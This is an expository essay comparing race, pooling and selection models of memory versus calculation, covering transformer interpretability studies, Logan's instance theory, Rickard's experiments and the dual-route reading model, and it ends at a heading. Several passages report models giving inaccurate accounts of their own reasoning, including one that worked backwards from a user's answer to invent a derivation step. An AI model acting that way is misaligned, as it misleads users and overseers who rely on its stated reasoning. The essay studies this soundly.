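# Race models of direct retrieval and step-by-step computation in language model answers

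## What does it mean for a language model to retrieve or to compute an answer?

A race model describes a system that can reach an answer by remembering it or by working it out. The system starts both processes at once and gives the answer from whichever finishes first. Psychologists developed these models for people doing arithmetic and similar tasks. Language models also seem able to reach an answer in both ways. Whether race models describe them too depends on what "remembering" and "working out" could mean in a program that produces text one fragment at a time.

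Suppose two language models are asked "What is 36 + 59?" One may have stored 95 as the answer because this exact sum appeared in its training text, on worksheets or in tables. The other may have to add because the sum never appeared in its training text. Both were trained on many examples of schoolbook addition, so either can write the same working if a user asks for it: six and nine make fifteen, write five and carry one; three, five and one make nine; the answer is 95. A reader can check the arithmetic in these steps but cannot tell from them whether the model computed 95 or retrieved it.

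Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, answered this sum. Some internal components estimated the rough size of the total (near 92), while others worked out its last digit using what amounts to a memorised table entry for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". Together these gave 95. The researchers found neither a stored 95 nor the schoolbook method. Yet when they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, which is correct arithmetic but not the process they had traced. How often this happens is unclear, since the tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

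### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters. Given a sequence of tokens, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely that token is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. Each run of the text through the whole network is called a forward pass and yields one token.

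Most current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, so the numbers at the equals sign can come to include information about the 36 and the 59. A block of artificial neurons, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the numbers at each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that each layer reads from a running sum, the residual stream, and adds its output to that sum without overwriting the work of earlier layers. The last step of the forward pass turns the final sum into scores for the next token. Two otherwise unrelated components can therefore both raise the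 score of the same answer.

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so an easy question gets as many as a hard one. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single forward pass can therefore carry out a set sequence of operations but cannot keep going until a problem is solved. A chain of thought, the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer, gets around this limit because every token the model writes becomes input to the next forward pass, making earlier results available to later steps. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* describes a proof by the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that the benefit only really begins once the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the input. For example, adding two 20-digit numbers by the simplest method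 takes twice as many steps as adding two 10-digit ones. Such proofs concern solving every instance of a problem, and a model may still solve particular instances in one pass. A sum like 36 + 59 needs no written steps, so any steps printed beside it are weak evidence of how the model reached the answer.

Users first got chains of thought by asking for them. Developers now train models, called reasoning models, to produce long ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI did this with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The laboratory rewarded its first such model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, only for giving a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the proper markers. It deliberately placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning, and the reward did not depend on whether the written steps produced the answer.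 During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains grew much longer.

DeepSeek-AI also made smaller reasoning models by distillation, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. The small model learns to produce both the derivations and the answers that the large model wrote. It could in principle learn to write text that looks like a derivation without learning to use it to reach the answer.

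### Retrieval and computation

A language model retrieves an answer when it produces it from a stored association between the question, or part of it, and the answer. It computes an answer when it works through intermediate steps, whether in writing or inside a forward pass.

Nwadike and colleagues draw different distinctions. They use "memorization" for near word-for-word reproduction, which fails when the wording changes much, and "comprehension" for looser associations that survive a paraphrase. Retrieval covers both. Their "reasoning" is narrower than computation because it requires a search in which intermediate results determine what to do next and when to stop. Adding two small numbers in a fixed number of layers is computation but would hardly qualify as reasoning in their sense.

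A model could answer the question "Which month comes six months after August?" by retrieving a stored "February" or by computing it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly clean case of computation inside a single forward pass. It found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. A set of 28 neurons in layer 18 does the adding, both for this question and for the other tasks studied, including plain sums. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that when its researchers changed the internal sum, the month in the answer changed too. They had to push the internal values to many times their natural size to get this effect, and they call their account compelling but incomplete.

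Most answers are harder to classify as retrieved or computed. A model that has seen a textbook solution often enough can reproduce all of it from memory, so an answer that shows every step of a calculation may still be recalled. A calculation can also consist of recalled facts. Most adults know 6 + 9 from memory, and Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to look it up too. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorts the sentences of reasoning traces into types, including one for starting a calculation and another for recalling facts and definitions.

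Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, built a theory on this mixture. Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Encyclopedia pages about countries name the capital and pages about cities describe the climate, but few pages connect France directly to an oceanic climate. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can go on to the climate of Paris, and each half is something it has often seen. In symbols, if *A* and *C* rarely occur together but *B* occurs with each of them, and *B* carries everything that *A* reveals about *C*, then

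P(*C* | *A*) = Σ P(*C* | *B*) · P(*B* | *A*), summed over the possible values of *B*.

The researchers trained small transformers on artificial data from networks of 100 linked variables, with only a few variables shown in each training example. They then asked the models for the probability of one variable given another, where the two had never appeared together in training. Writing out the variables in between made the estimates more accurate, but only when the training examples had shown neighbouring variables together. On this account, each step in a chain of thought can be a retrieval, while the model computes the connection between the steps.

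Even that division is less clear at the level of single neurons. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four language models do arithmetic neither by a general algorithm nor by memorised sums. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough for correct answers, and most of these neurons respond to some simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, one neuron becomes active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons raise the scores of numbers that fit other ranges and patterns, and their combined effect gives 158 the highest score. It seems fairer to call the whole process a computation with memorised parts, since no single neuron holds the answer to 226 − 68, although one could call each pattern a small memory. It would be retrieval if the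 model had stored 158 as the answer to that question. For cases between retrieval and computation, the label depends on the level of detail at which one examines the model.

### Correct, valid and causally effective derivations

Whether the final answer is right, whether the written steps are valid, and whether those steps caused the answer are separate questions that need different evidence. An answer key is enough to judge correctness. To judge validity, a person or program must check that each step is sound and that the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. Both checks can be done without the model. Establishing that the steps caused the answer requires an intervention on the model, such as changing a step that should matter and seeing whether the answer changes.

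*GRACE* (2026), a test of how well models reason over a supplied text, found that 49.5% of the derivations with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the correct answer. *GRACE* calls a step "unfaithful" if it departs from the supplied text, so the figure is evidence about whether the steps were valid more than about what caused the answer. One of its two illustrations is a clear case of retrieval in the middle of a derivation, where the model bypassed the text and used a memorised fact that happened to fit.

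Valid steps can also be idle. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored single steps by making small random changes to the numbers in them. After each change they used forced answering, which means cutting off the chain of thought and making the model answer at once, and they measured how far the probability of the original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered too, and averaged the sizes of the two shifts:

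score = ½ (|shift with earlier steps intact| + |shift with earlier steps altered|).

The second measurement accounts for steps that look useless only because nearby steps carry the same information. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, roughly 35% of the steps written by the language model Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less, meaning that altering them changed the answer's probability by at most half a percentage point. Even a step in which the model checks its own work can have no effect on the answer. In one example, the researchers corrupted the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model still gave the wrong answer.

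Such a score does not mean that the model retrieved the answer. The model may have computed it inside its forward passes or at some other step, or settled on it early and kept writing. Some steps clearly do contribute to the answer. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring steps, accuracy fell quickly, but they could delete up to half of the steps, starting with the lowest-scoring, with little loss.

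A step can be both effective and invalid, as when a slip in the third line produces a wrong total in the last. A written derivation can also be a post-hoc explanation, which justifies an answer fixed by some other process. For example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23423, which it cannot work out directly, together with an answer that a user had supposedly got by hand. The model worked backwards from the user's answer to an intermediate value that would lead to it, then presented that value as a step in the derivation.

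Whether an answer is correct is a poor guide to whether the model retrieved or computed it. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how much a model's predictions depended on earlier text other than the steps that logically supported them. This dependence rose fairly consistently with the model's uncertainty about its answer, but was only weakly or inconsistently associated with whether the answer was correct.

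### Why the route matters

How a model gets an answer matters when it faces a related question. A stored answer of 95 for 36 + 59 doesn't answer 37 + 59, while a procedure for adding answers both. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants the first sum, and a valid derivation supports its conclusion however the model reached it. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) cites two findings about failures on related problems. Dziri and colleagues showed that high scores on multi-step tasks can rest on pattern matching that fails when the problems change systematically, and Berglund and colleagues showed that models trained on "A is B" frequently fail to infer "B is A".

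The distinction between retrieval and computation also matters for interpreting benchmark scores, which are supposed to predict performance on questions outside the benchmark. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two ways in which training data can make that prediction unreliable. If the data included the test questions themselves, the test measures memory. If it included only similar questions, the effect depends on how many. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type may have to reason about the fourth, but after ten thousand it may only need to apply a familiar pattern. One remedy is to replace a fixed set of questions with many controlled variants. Some test questions don't require computation at all. For example, one in MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, and nobody could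 derive "appeal to ignorance" from the question alone.

Whether a model retrieved or computed its answer matters most to people who read its reasoning. People inspect chains of thought to find out why a model gave an answer, and some developers monitor them for signs of misbehaviour. Anthropic has raised the concern that the written steps may not be the ones the model took, but a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached. If so, a reader who finds no fault in the steps has checked the argument but learned little about the model.

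### Race, pooling and selection

If a model can both retrieve and compute, the two processes could combine in different ways. In a race model, both run in parallel and only the first to finish determines the response, as in instance theory, the psychologist Gordon Logan's account of how practice replaces calculation with recall. In a pooling model, both run in parallel and add evidence to a shared output, as in the dual-route cascaded model of reading aloud. In a selection model, the system chooses one process at the start and completes only that one.

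Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small four-layer transformer on 40,000 four-digit additions and gave 5% of them false answers, which the model could reproduce only by memorising them. At layer 2, they recovered the first digit of the true sum from the residual stream in about half of the falsified cases, and the memorised false digit in only about a tenth. One layer later, they recovered the false digit almost every time. If the model had simply switched to memory for those sums, no trace of the true total should have appeared inside it.

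That is evidence against selection, at least in this toy model, but it isn't evidence for a race. If we treat depth in the network as time, the true sum was ahead at layer 2, but the model still gave the memorised answer.

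## How does memory come to outrun calculation with practice?

In a race model, the process that finishes first supplies the answer, even if it was behind half-way through. In people, practice changes which process finishes first. A child who first adds 3 and 4 by counting soon remembers that the answer is 7. *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) explains this change by proposing that each encounter with the sum stores another memory of the answer, which adds another chance that the child will recall it before finishing the count. The explanation doesn't require the child to get better at counting.

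Many psychologists at the time thought such changes happen because practice gradually removes a novice's need to attend to every step. Logan thought instead that novices are slow because they have nothing to remember yet. He then had to explain how a growing store of memories makes answers come faster, and why the gains get smaller with practice.

### Instance theory

The theory starts with a person who has only an algorithm, meaning any general procedure that is good enough for the task, such as counting. It makes three assumptions. Attending to a problem is enough to store it in memory, whether or not the person is trying to learn (obligatory encoding). Attending to a problem is also enough to retrieve whatever the person has already stored about it (obligatory retrieval). Each encounter leaves a separate trace, or instance, which holds the person's goal, the problem, their interpretation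 of it and their response (instance representation).

Logan claims only that each assumption has some support. Experiments on incidental learning show that people remember much of what they attend to even when they aren't asked to learn it. The Stroop effect suggests that retrieval is hard to prevent. People are slower to name the colour of red ink when it spells BLUE, because the word brings the wrong colour to mind. Neither storage nor retrieval has to work well every time. A distracted person may store a poor trace, and a memory may arrive too late to be useful.

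The assumption that traces are separate is harder to defend, since many theories hold that practice strengthens a single record. To test it, Logan showed people strings of letters, some up to 16 times. Some participants always made the same judgement, such as whether the string was an English word. Others alternated between that judgement and whether the string was pronounceable. Among people who began with the word judgement, alternating reduced the speed-up but did not make them worse at estimating how often each string had appeared. If practice had only strengthened a link between a string and a response, the competing responses should have cancelled out and left a poor record of how often the string had appeared. Logan concedes that a theory with both strengths and separate traces would also fit the results, though it would be more complicated.

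On this account, practice only adds memory traces and leaves the algorithm and the retrieval process unchanged, so people should improve on the problems they have practised and not on others. In another of Logan's experiments, people sped up far more on 20 letter strings that they saw 16 times each than on new ones.

### The power law of practice

Practice speeds people up a great deal at first and then less and less. Psychologists describe the pattern with a power function:

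RT = *a* + *b* · *N*^(−*c*)

Here RT is the response time and *N* is the number of times the person has done the task. The constant *a* is the lower limit on response time, *b* is how far the first attempt exceeds that limit, and *c* is the rate of learning. With *a* = 1 second, *b* = 4 seconds and *c* = 0.5, the first attempt takes 5 seconds, the fourth takes 3 and the sixteenth takes 2. *Shapes of Reaction-Time Distributions and Shapes of Learning Curves* (Logan, 1992) reports that Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom reviewed fifty years of experiments in 1981 and found that the curve fitted the practice data in all of them. Psychologists came to call the curve the power law of practice.

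Most theories of skill can reproduce the law with suitable settings. In instance theory, it follows from a race among the traces. The theory assumes that the retrieval times of a problem's traces vary randomly from one occasion to the next, independently and with the same distribution. The person answers with whichever trace is retrieved first. More traces make it more likely that one will be unusually quick. But the quicker the best time already is, the less likely a new trace is to beat it, so each added trace helps less than the one before.

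The algebra is short if retrieval times follow a Weibull distribution, a flexible family of curves in which a number *k* sets the shape. With *k* = 1 the shortest times are the most common. With *k* around 2 the curve has the lopsided hump typical of real response times, and near 3.6 it resembles a bell curve. The probability that a single trace has not yet arrived at time *t* is

exp[−(*t*/*s*)^*k*],

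where *s* sets the time scale. The probability that none of *n* independent traces has arrived is this expression multiplied by itself *n* times:

exp[−*n*(*t*/*s*)^*k*] = exp[−(*t* / (*s* · *n*^(−1/*k*)))^*k*].

The right-hand side is another Weibull distribution with the same shape, but its time scale is *s* · *n*^(−1/*k*) instead of *s*. The mean and the standard deviation are therefore both proportional to *n*^(−1/*k*). Apart from the fixed time it takes to see the problem and make a response, this is the power law with *c* = 1/*k*. Halving the mean retrieval time for a single trace takes four traces if *k* is 2 and sixteen if *k* is 4.

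Besides the power law, the race model predicts that the standard deviation of response times should fall with the same exponent as the mean, and that this exponent should be the reciprocal of the Weibull's shape parameter. In principle, one could therefore predict how steeply people will improve from the shape of their response time distribution. Logan tested these predictions on 12 data sets from two experiments and mostly confirmed them.

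The choice of the Weibull needs a separate justification. The minimum of a large sample of times tends towards a Weibull distribution under fairly general conditions, because times cannot fall below zero. This is similar to the way averages of large samples tend towards a bell curve. But a person may have only five or ten traces of a problem, and Logan also assumed in his fits that times follow a Weibull distribution from the start of practice. In 1995 the psychologist Hans Colonius disputed the grounds for using this distribution, and Logan replied the same year.

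### Memory against the algorithm

The traces race each other, and the fastest of them races the algorithm. An example with invented numbers shows how memory comes to win. Suppose all times follow the exponential distribution, which is the Weibull with *k* = 1. Each process then has a constant rate of finishing, and a rate of 0.1 per second means an average time of 10 seconds. Let the algorithm have that rate and each trace a rate of 0.025 per second, which is an average of 40 seconds. In a race between exponential processes the rates add up, so with *n* traces

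mean time = 1 / (0.1 + 0.025*n*)

chance that memory wins = 0.025*n* / (0.1 + 0.025*n*).

| Stored traces | Mean time to answer | Races that memory wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 seconds | 0% |
| 4 | 5 seconds | 50% |
| 16 | 2 seconds | 80% |
| 36 | 1 second | 90% |

A single memory trace takes four times as long as the algorithm on average, but the fastest of 36 traces beats the algorithm nine times out of ten, with no change in the algorithm's own speed.

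With 16 traces, the mean time is 2 seconds whether memory or the algorithm wins. The algorithm would still take 10 seconds on average if it ran alone, but it wins the race only when it happens to finish quickly. A person's calculated answers can therefore get faster with practice even if the person hasn't become better at calculating. An observer also can't infer from a fast answer that the person remembered it.

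Exponential times are convenient but unrealistic. They fix *c* at 1, but most measured exponents are smaller. They also make the standard deviation equal to the mean, while in real data the mean is typically three to five times the standard deviation. Logan therefore simulated races with bell-shaped distributions of times. The algorithm averaged 350, 400 or 450 milliseconds, with three levels of variability, and each trace averaged 400 or 500 milliseconds. For every trial he drew one time for the algorithm and one for each earlier presentation of the problem, and took the shortest.

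Across all these conditions, the algorithm won an average of 21% of races after 16 presentations and 16% after 32. After 32 presentations, memory won 93% of races when traces took an average of 400 milliseconds to retrieve, but only 76% when they took 500. An algorithm with more variable run times won more often than a steadier one with the same average, because more of its runs were very quick. The gap between the slowest and fastest algorithms shrank from 97 milliseconds on the first presentation to 15 on the thirty-second.

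The proof of the power law does not strictly hold once an algorithm joins the race, because the algorithm's times need not follow the same distribution as the traces' times. In the simulations, power functions still explained at least 99% of the variation in the results. But the simulated algorithm and traces had fairly similar average times, whereas real calculations can take several times as long as remembering the answer.

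Logan was also less committed to the race than readers of later summaries of the theory might think. He introduced it as the simplest way to model a choice between memory and the algorithm, and he allowed that people might at some point decide to trust memory and abandon the algorithm.

### Alphabet arithmetic

To study the change in adults, Logan needed arithmetic they did not already know, so he asked people whether equations that add numbers to letters, such as A + 2 = C, were true. To check E + 5 = K, most people count five letters on from E, arrive at J and answer "false". Each step takes about 400 to 500 milliseconds, so at first response times rise in a straight line with the number added, called the addend.

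Each participant practised with ten letters from one half of the alphabet and the addends 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each combination had a true and a false version, making 80 equations, and each equation appeared 72 times over 12 sessions. For true equations with an addend of 2, the power function fitted to response times falls from about 2.4 seconds to 1.4 seconds by the tenth presentation and 0.9 seconds by the last. The standard deviations also fell, and a single exponent for response times and their standard deviations fitted about as well as two separate ones.

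By the end of practice, the addend made almost no difference to participants' times. In a thirteenth session, they worked with the other half of the alphabet, and their times rose sharply and again increased by about 400 milliseconds per step. This is good evidence that they had memorized particular answers rather than learned to count faster, but it doesn't show that memory and counting had been racing.

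Comparing practised with unpractised problems is one of the few ways to tell whether performance comes from memory. Logan knew of no accepted criterion for deciding this, and he pointed out that the comparison requires knowing a person's history with the task. For a language model, that means knowing what was in its training data.

The power functions did not fit perfectly, because people suddenly began to improve faster on equations with an addend of 5 after about 24 presentations. Several participants said they had deliberately memorised these equations because they were the hardest. When Logan tried the task himself, he remembered that G + 5 = L by thinking of his own name, Gordon Logan. Fitting one curve to the first 24 presentations and another to the rest cut the typical error for true equations from 206 to 90 milliseconds.

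Logan suggested that people had first relied on an inefficient form of memory and then on a better one. This explanation is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the results, and it gives deliberate effort a larger role than one would expect in a theory where attention alone is enough to store a memory. He also noted that rival theories predicted smooth curves too, so the break was evidence against all of them.

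### Rickard's theory of one strategy at a time

Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, pointed out that the fitted curves underestimated people's times in the middle of practice and overestimated them towards the end. This was clear for addends of 4 as well as for the hardest equations, which had addends of 5. He proposed that people either calculate or remember on any given trial, and that the curve of average times bends as they switch from calculating to remembering.

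His component power laws theory is a selection model, but calculation and direct retrieval both start when a person sees a problem. They compete until one suppresses the other, and the person completes only the process that wins. Neither this theory nor Logan's combines evidence from the two processes, as a pooling model would.

Rickard rules out a full race because calculation itself depends on memory. In his experiments, people learned an invented operation called pound arithmetic. To solve 4 # 17, they subtracted 4 from 17 to get 13, added 1 to get 14, and added that to 17 to get 31. A person who knows that 17 − 4 = 13 retrieves that fact from memory. If people can complete only one retrieval at a time, they cannot retrieve 13 as the first step of the calculation while also retrieving 31 as the final answer. Direct retrieval therefore competes only with the first step, and if the first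 step wins, the person goes through the rest of the calculation.

Practice, in this theory, strengthens a single record of each problem instead of adding separate traces. Calculation and retrieval each get faster according to their own power function. If a person calculates on a proportion *P* of trials, the overall average is

mean time = *P* · (mean time when calculating) + (1 − *P*) · (mean time when retrieving).

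As *P* falls from 1 to 0, the average moves from the slower curve to the faster one, and a single power function may not describe the whole course of learning.

A mixture of two strategies also affects variability:

variance = *P* · (variance when calculating) + (1 − *P*) · (variance when retrieving) + *P*(1 − *P*) · (difference between the mean times)².

Suppose calculation takes 4 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 1 second, and retrieval takes 1 second with a standard deviation of 0.3. When a person uses each half the time, the overall standard deviation is about 1.7 seconds, higher than for either strategy alone. If a person switches gradually from calculation to retrieval, their response times should therefore become more variable before becoming less variable. In Logan's simulated races, by contrast, the standard deviation fell with practice. Compton and Logan compared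 the two kinds of model in 1991 and concluded that the variability of people's response times favoured the race model. The test is limited because a race between a slow but steady algorithm and an erratic memory could also raise variability for a while.

### Rickard's experiments

Rickard gave students 90 exposures to each of 12 problems in pound arithmetic over five sessions. After a third of the problems, they pressed a key to report whether they had used the algorithm, retrieved the answer or done something else. He analysed the results of 18 students who changed strategy during the experiment. By about the sixtieth exposure, these students reported retrieval on nearly every trial. For 41% of the problems, they switched in a single step, using only the algorithm before and only retrieval afterwards.

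A single power function again showed systematic misfits, which disappeared when Rickard fitted calculated and retrieved answers separately. His theory and instance theory each explained 94% of the variation, but his needed nine adjustable parameters and instance theory needed five. The experiment's support for his theory therefore depends more on the pattern of the misfits than on their overall size.

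Another student reported using the algorithm almost throughout. He was among the fastest at the start and the slowest of all 19 by the end, but his times followed a smooth power function, as would be expected if changing strategy is what makes times depart from such a function. His improvement is also a problem for the strict form of instance theory, in which the algorithm never gets faster. A race can make calculated answers faster because only the quick calculations finish before memory does, but this student seems to have hardly used his memory. Logan had already accepted that the assumption of a fixed algorithm was unlikely to be true in general.

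Rickard noted that other researchers had independently concluded that the power law holds within each strategy but not for the task as a whole. But a bent curve doesn't rule out a race. In the worked example above, the mean time with *n* traces is 40/(*n* + 4) seconds. On logarithmic scales, this curve also starts shallow and becomes steeper, because the algorithm wins many races early in practice. Rickard compared his theory with a single power function, which only approximates the race that Logan described.

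His second experiment is a better test because the theories predict different effects of difficulty. In a race, a slower algorithm loses to memory after less practice. If the algorithm in the worked example took 20 seconds on average instead of 10, memory would win half the races after two traces instead of four. In Rickard's theory, only the first step competes with retrieval, so the number of steps that follow should make no difference.

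Rickard had 21 students practise alphabet arithmetic with addends of 3, 5 and 7. Over the whole experiment, they reported retrieval on 79.4%, 79.1% and 79.9% of trials respectively. Counting seven letters takes much longer than counting three, yet students did not rely on memory any sooner for the larger addends. Retrieval times did not differ reliably between addends either. If retrieval and calculation were racing, these times should have differed, at least early in practice, because a slow retrieval can win only if the calculation is even slower. Rickard's theory also fitted the results slightly better than instance theory this time, explaining 97% of the variation against 95%, with ten adjustable parameters rather than fifteen.

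This is the hardest of his results to reconcile with a simple race. A race could still explain it if equations with large addends leave weaker memory traces, which would delay retrieval just as the longer count delays the algorithm, but the two delays would have to cancel out almost exactly.

The results also fit poorly with the prediction that the mean and the standard deviation fall at the same rate. In pound arithmetic, the mean fell faster for 16 of the 18 students. In alphabet arithmetic, the standard deviation fell faster for most students when the addend was 3, but the mean fell faster for most when the addend was 5. Rickard acknowledged that Logan had since described conditions in which the two rates need not match, so these results may count only against a strict version of the theory.

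The theories largely agree that what people store through practice works in only one direction. After practice, Rickard rearranged some of the pound problems, so that students who had learned 4 # 17 = 31 had to find the missing number in 4 # __ = 31. They mostly went back to calculating, and were about as slow as on problems they had never seen. They made errors on 25% of the rearranged problems but on only 2.4% of the familiar ones. Instance theory can explain these results if its traces also work in only one direction.

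### Evidence on whether both processes run at once

Asking people is the most direct way to find out whether they calculate and remember at the same time. Compton and Logan did this with alphabet arithmetic. After selected trials, participants said they had counted (20% of the time), remembered (56%) or done both at once (24%). The reports of doing both fit a race between the two processes. They came mostly in the middle of the transition from counting to remembering, and response times on those trials fell between those for counting and for remembering.

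The follow-up experiment was less favourable. When participants could choose from a longer list, which included counting first and then remembering, only 9% of their reports described doing both at once, and about half the participants never reported this. Rickard suspects that in the main experiment people chose "both" when they could not tell what they had done. Compton and Logan themselves doubted that people could make such fine distinctions.

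The same doubt applies to Rickard's own evidence. His students could report using the algorithm, retrieval or something else, but he did not offer "both" as an option. Even in a race, one process wins on each trial. A student who noticed only the winner would give the same reports under either theory, so the clean switches Rickard found could have come from a race.

Experiments with two tasks avoid this reliance on introspection. The psychologist Harold Pashler and his colleagues gave people two simple tasks in quick succession, such as judging whether a tone was high or low and making a decision about something on a screen. Rickard reports that people could not select both responses at once, even when they spoke one and pressed a key for the other. The limit remained after 2,500 trials of practice. Carrier and Pashler found a similar limit when one of the tasks was to recall a word or other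 item that people had learned to pair with a cue. If people cannot retrieve a memory while choosing a response to a tone, it seems unlikely that they can retrieve an answer while retrieving the steps of a calculation.

A defender of instance theory can reply that those memories were too new for retrieval to have become automatic, and Rickard accepted this. He thought the critical experiment would add the second task only after people had practiced enough to make retrieval automatic, and in 1997 no one had done it. Even that experiment would pair retrieval with an unrelated task, whereas instance theory requires retrieval to run alongside a calculation of the same answer.

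## Do two routes race, or do they add their outputs together?

Remembering a sum and calculating it normally give the same answer, but in reading aloud, memory and letter-sound rules can give different pronunciations. A reader may remember how to say PINT or may work it out from the usual sounds of its letters, which would make it rhyme with MINT. If both processes start at once, what people say and how long they take should depend on how the processes combine.

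In 1973 the psychologists Forster and Chambers proposed that readers always start computing a word's pronunciation and searching memory for the word at the same time, and that whichever process finishes first determines what they say. This was a race model, proposed fifteen years before Logan's theory of practice. In 1977 Baron compared two processes in reading to two hoses filling a bucket, where the second hose helps even if it delivers less water than the first. Baron was explaining how readers get from print to meaning, but his comparison also fits a pooling model of reading aloud, in which neither process has to produce the pronunciation alone.

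### The dual-route cascaded model

Max Coltheart and four colleagues built a pooling model as a computer program, the dual-route cascaded model, described in *DRC* (2001). Its lexical route retrieves the stored pronunciations of whole words. Its rule route computes a pronunciation by converting graphemes (letters or groups of letters such as TH) into the phonemes (single speech sounds) they usually stand for. The program handles only words and nonwords of one syllable, and it has no working model of meaning.

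In a cascaded system, each part passes on partial results before it finishes. Robidoux and Besner (2017), in *Reading Aloud*, compare this to water running down a flight of stairs. In a race, a route can't affect the response until it has a complete answer.

The program runs in cycles, and on each one it updates the activation of every letter, word and phoneme unit, which is a number between 0 and 1. On cycle 0 it switches on units for the strokes that make up the printed letters. Strokes begin to activate letters on cycle 1, letters begin to activate the spellings of whole words on cycle 2, spellings begin to activate stored pronunciations on cycle 3, and pronunciations begin to activate their phonemes on cycle 4. Each step continues on all later cycles. Activation also flows backwards, so the stored spelling PINT strengthens the letters P, I, N and T. Rare words become active more slowly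 because the program slightly inhibits them.

The rule route starts at cycle 10 with the first letter and takes in another about every 17 cycles. At cycle *t* it is working with the first

⌊1 + (*t* − 10)/17⌋ letters,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For DESK, it has only D until about cycle 27, DE until about cycle 44 and DES until about cycle 61. Without the late start, the model would have serious difficulty with irregular words, which are words that break the rules.

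Both routes feed the same phoneme units. Adelman and Brown (2008), in *Methods of Testing and Diagnosing Model Error*, set out the arithmetic. If a phoneme has activation *a* on one cycle, its activation on the next is

(1 − *d*) · *a* + *r* · *e*,

where *d* is a rate of decay and *r* sets the general speed of the model. The term *e* depends on the phoneme's net input *n*. If *n* is positive, *e* = *n*(1 − *a*), so growth slows as the activation nears 1. If *n* is negative, *e* = *n* · *a*. The net input is a sum:

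*n* = support from the rules + support from stored words − inhibition from rival words and phonemes.

This sum makes the model a pooling model. Both routes can raise the activation of the same phoneme, just as two components of a transformer can raise the score of the same token. The response is ready when every phoneme, including the blank that marks the end of the word, has reached an activation of 0.43. The model's reading time is the number of cycles this takes.

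### Regular words, irregular words and nonwords

For MINT, both routes support the same four phonemes. For PINT, they agree on three but support different vowels. The lexical route starts activating the correct vowel at cycle 4, while the rule route reaches the letter I only at about cycle 27. The correct vowel normally prevails, but PINT takes longer than MINT. *Inhibitory Control Predicts Growth in Irregular Word Reading* discusses a similar case, BREAK, which the rules would turn into "breek". The rule route still helps the reader say BREAK correctly because it supports the right consonants. In a race between finished pronunciations, a route with one wrong phoneme could not help.

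A nonword has no stored pronunciation. *List context effects in languages with opaque and transparent orthographies* gives the example of BONT, which partly activates FONT, BENT and BOND. These words lend some support to its phonemes, but only the rules can supply the whole sequence. This support seems to help, since people read nonwords such as SARE, which resembles CARE, SORE and SANE, faster than nonwords such as ZUCE, which resembles few words. A simple race doesn't explain the difference, because a search for a word that isn't in memory never finishes.

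The model misreads nonwords if the lexical route is too strong and irregular words if it is too weak. Coltheart's group chose the strengths of the two routes by hand.

To find out why irregular words are slow, Adelman and Brown removed SPAT from the model's memory and put it back with either its usual pronunciation or an invented one, "shpat". The model took 85 cycles to say "spat" and 100 to say "shpat". For "shpat", the rule route supported "s" and never "sh", so the first phoneme was the last to reach the threshold. Nearly all of the delay came from this missing support and very little from "s" inhibiting "sh". In Baron's terms, irregular words are slow mainly because only one hose is filling part of the bucket. Adelman and Brown had fitted the simulation's settings to human reading times, so the balance between the two causes may differ under the original settings.

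### What people do with irregular words

The model predicts that irregular words take longer to read than regular ones. The delay should be larger for rare words because the lexical route activates them slowly, which gives the rule route more time to interfere. It should also be larger when the irregularity comes early, as in CHEF, than when it comes late, as in CROW. By the time the rule route reaches a late irregularity, the lexical route has often nearly finished.

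Adelman and Brown tested these predictions on average human reading times for about 2,700 words. After allowing for other differences between the words, they found that irregular words took about 8 milliseconds longer, and that the delay was larger for rare words. The larger delay for rare words may depend on the measure. In *NDRA*, Hendrix, Ramscar and Baayen (2019) used another large set of reading times to test whether having similar spellings with different pronunciations slows rare words more, and found the evidence "subtle at best".

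The position of the irregularity matters too. In *Serial Processing in Reading Aloud* (1994), Coltheart and Rastle reported that the delay for 96 rare irregular words fell steadily as the first irregularity moved from the first position to the fifth. In Adelman and Brown's data, an irregularity slowed responses by about 27 milliseconds in the first position and 7 in both the second and the third. Their fitted version of the model predicted delays of 14, 10 and 4 milliseconds, which also decrease with position, but too gradually.

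### The objection to the horse race

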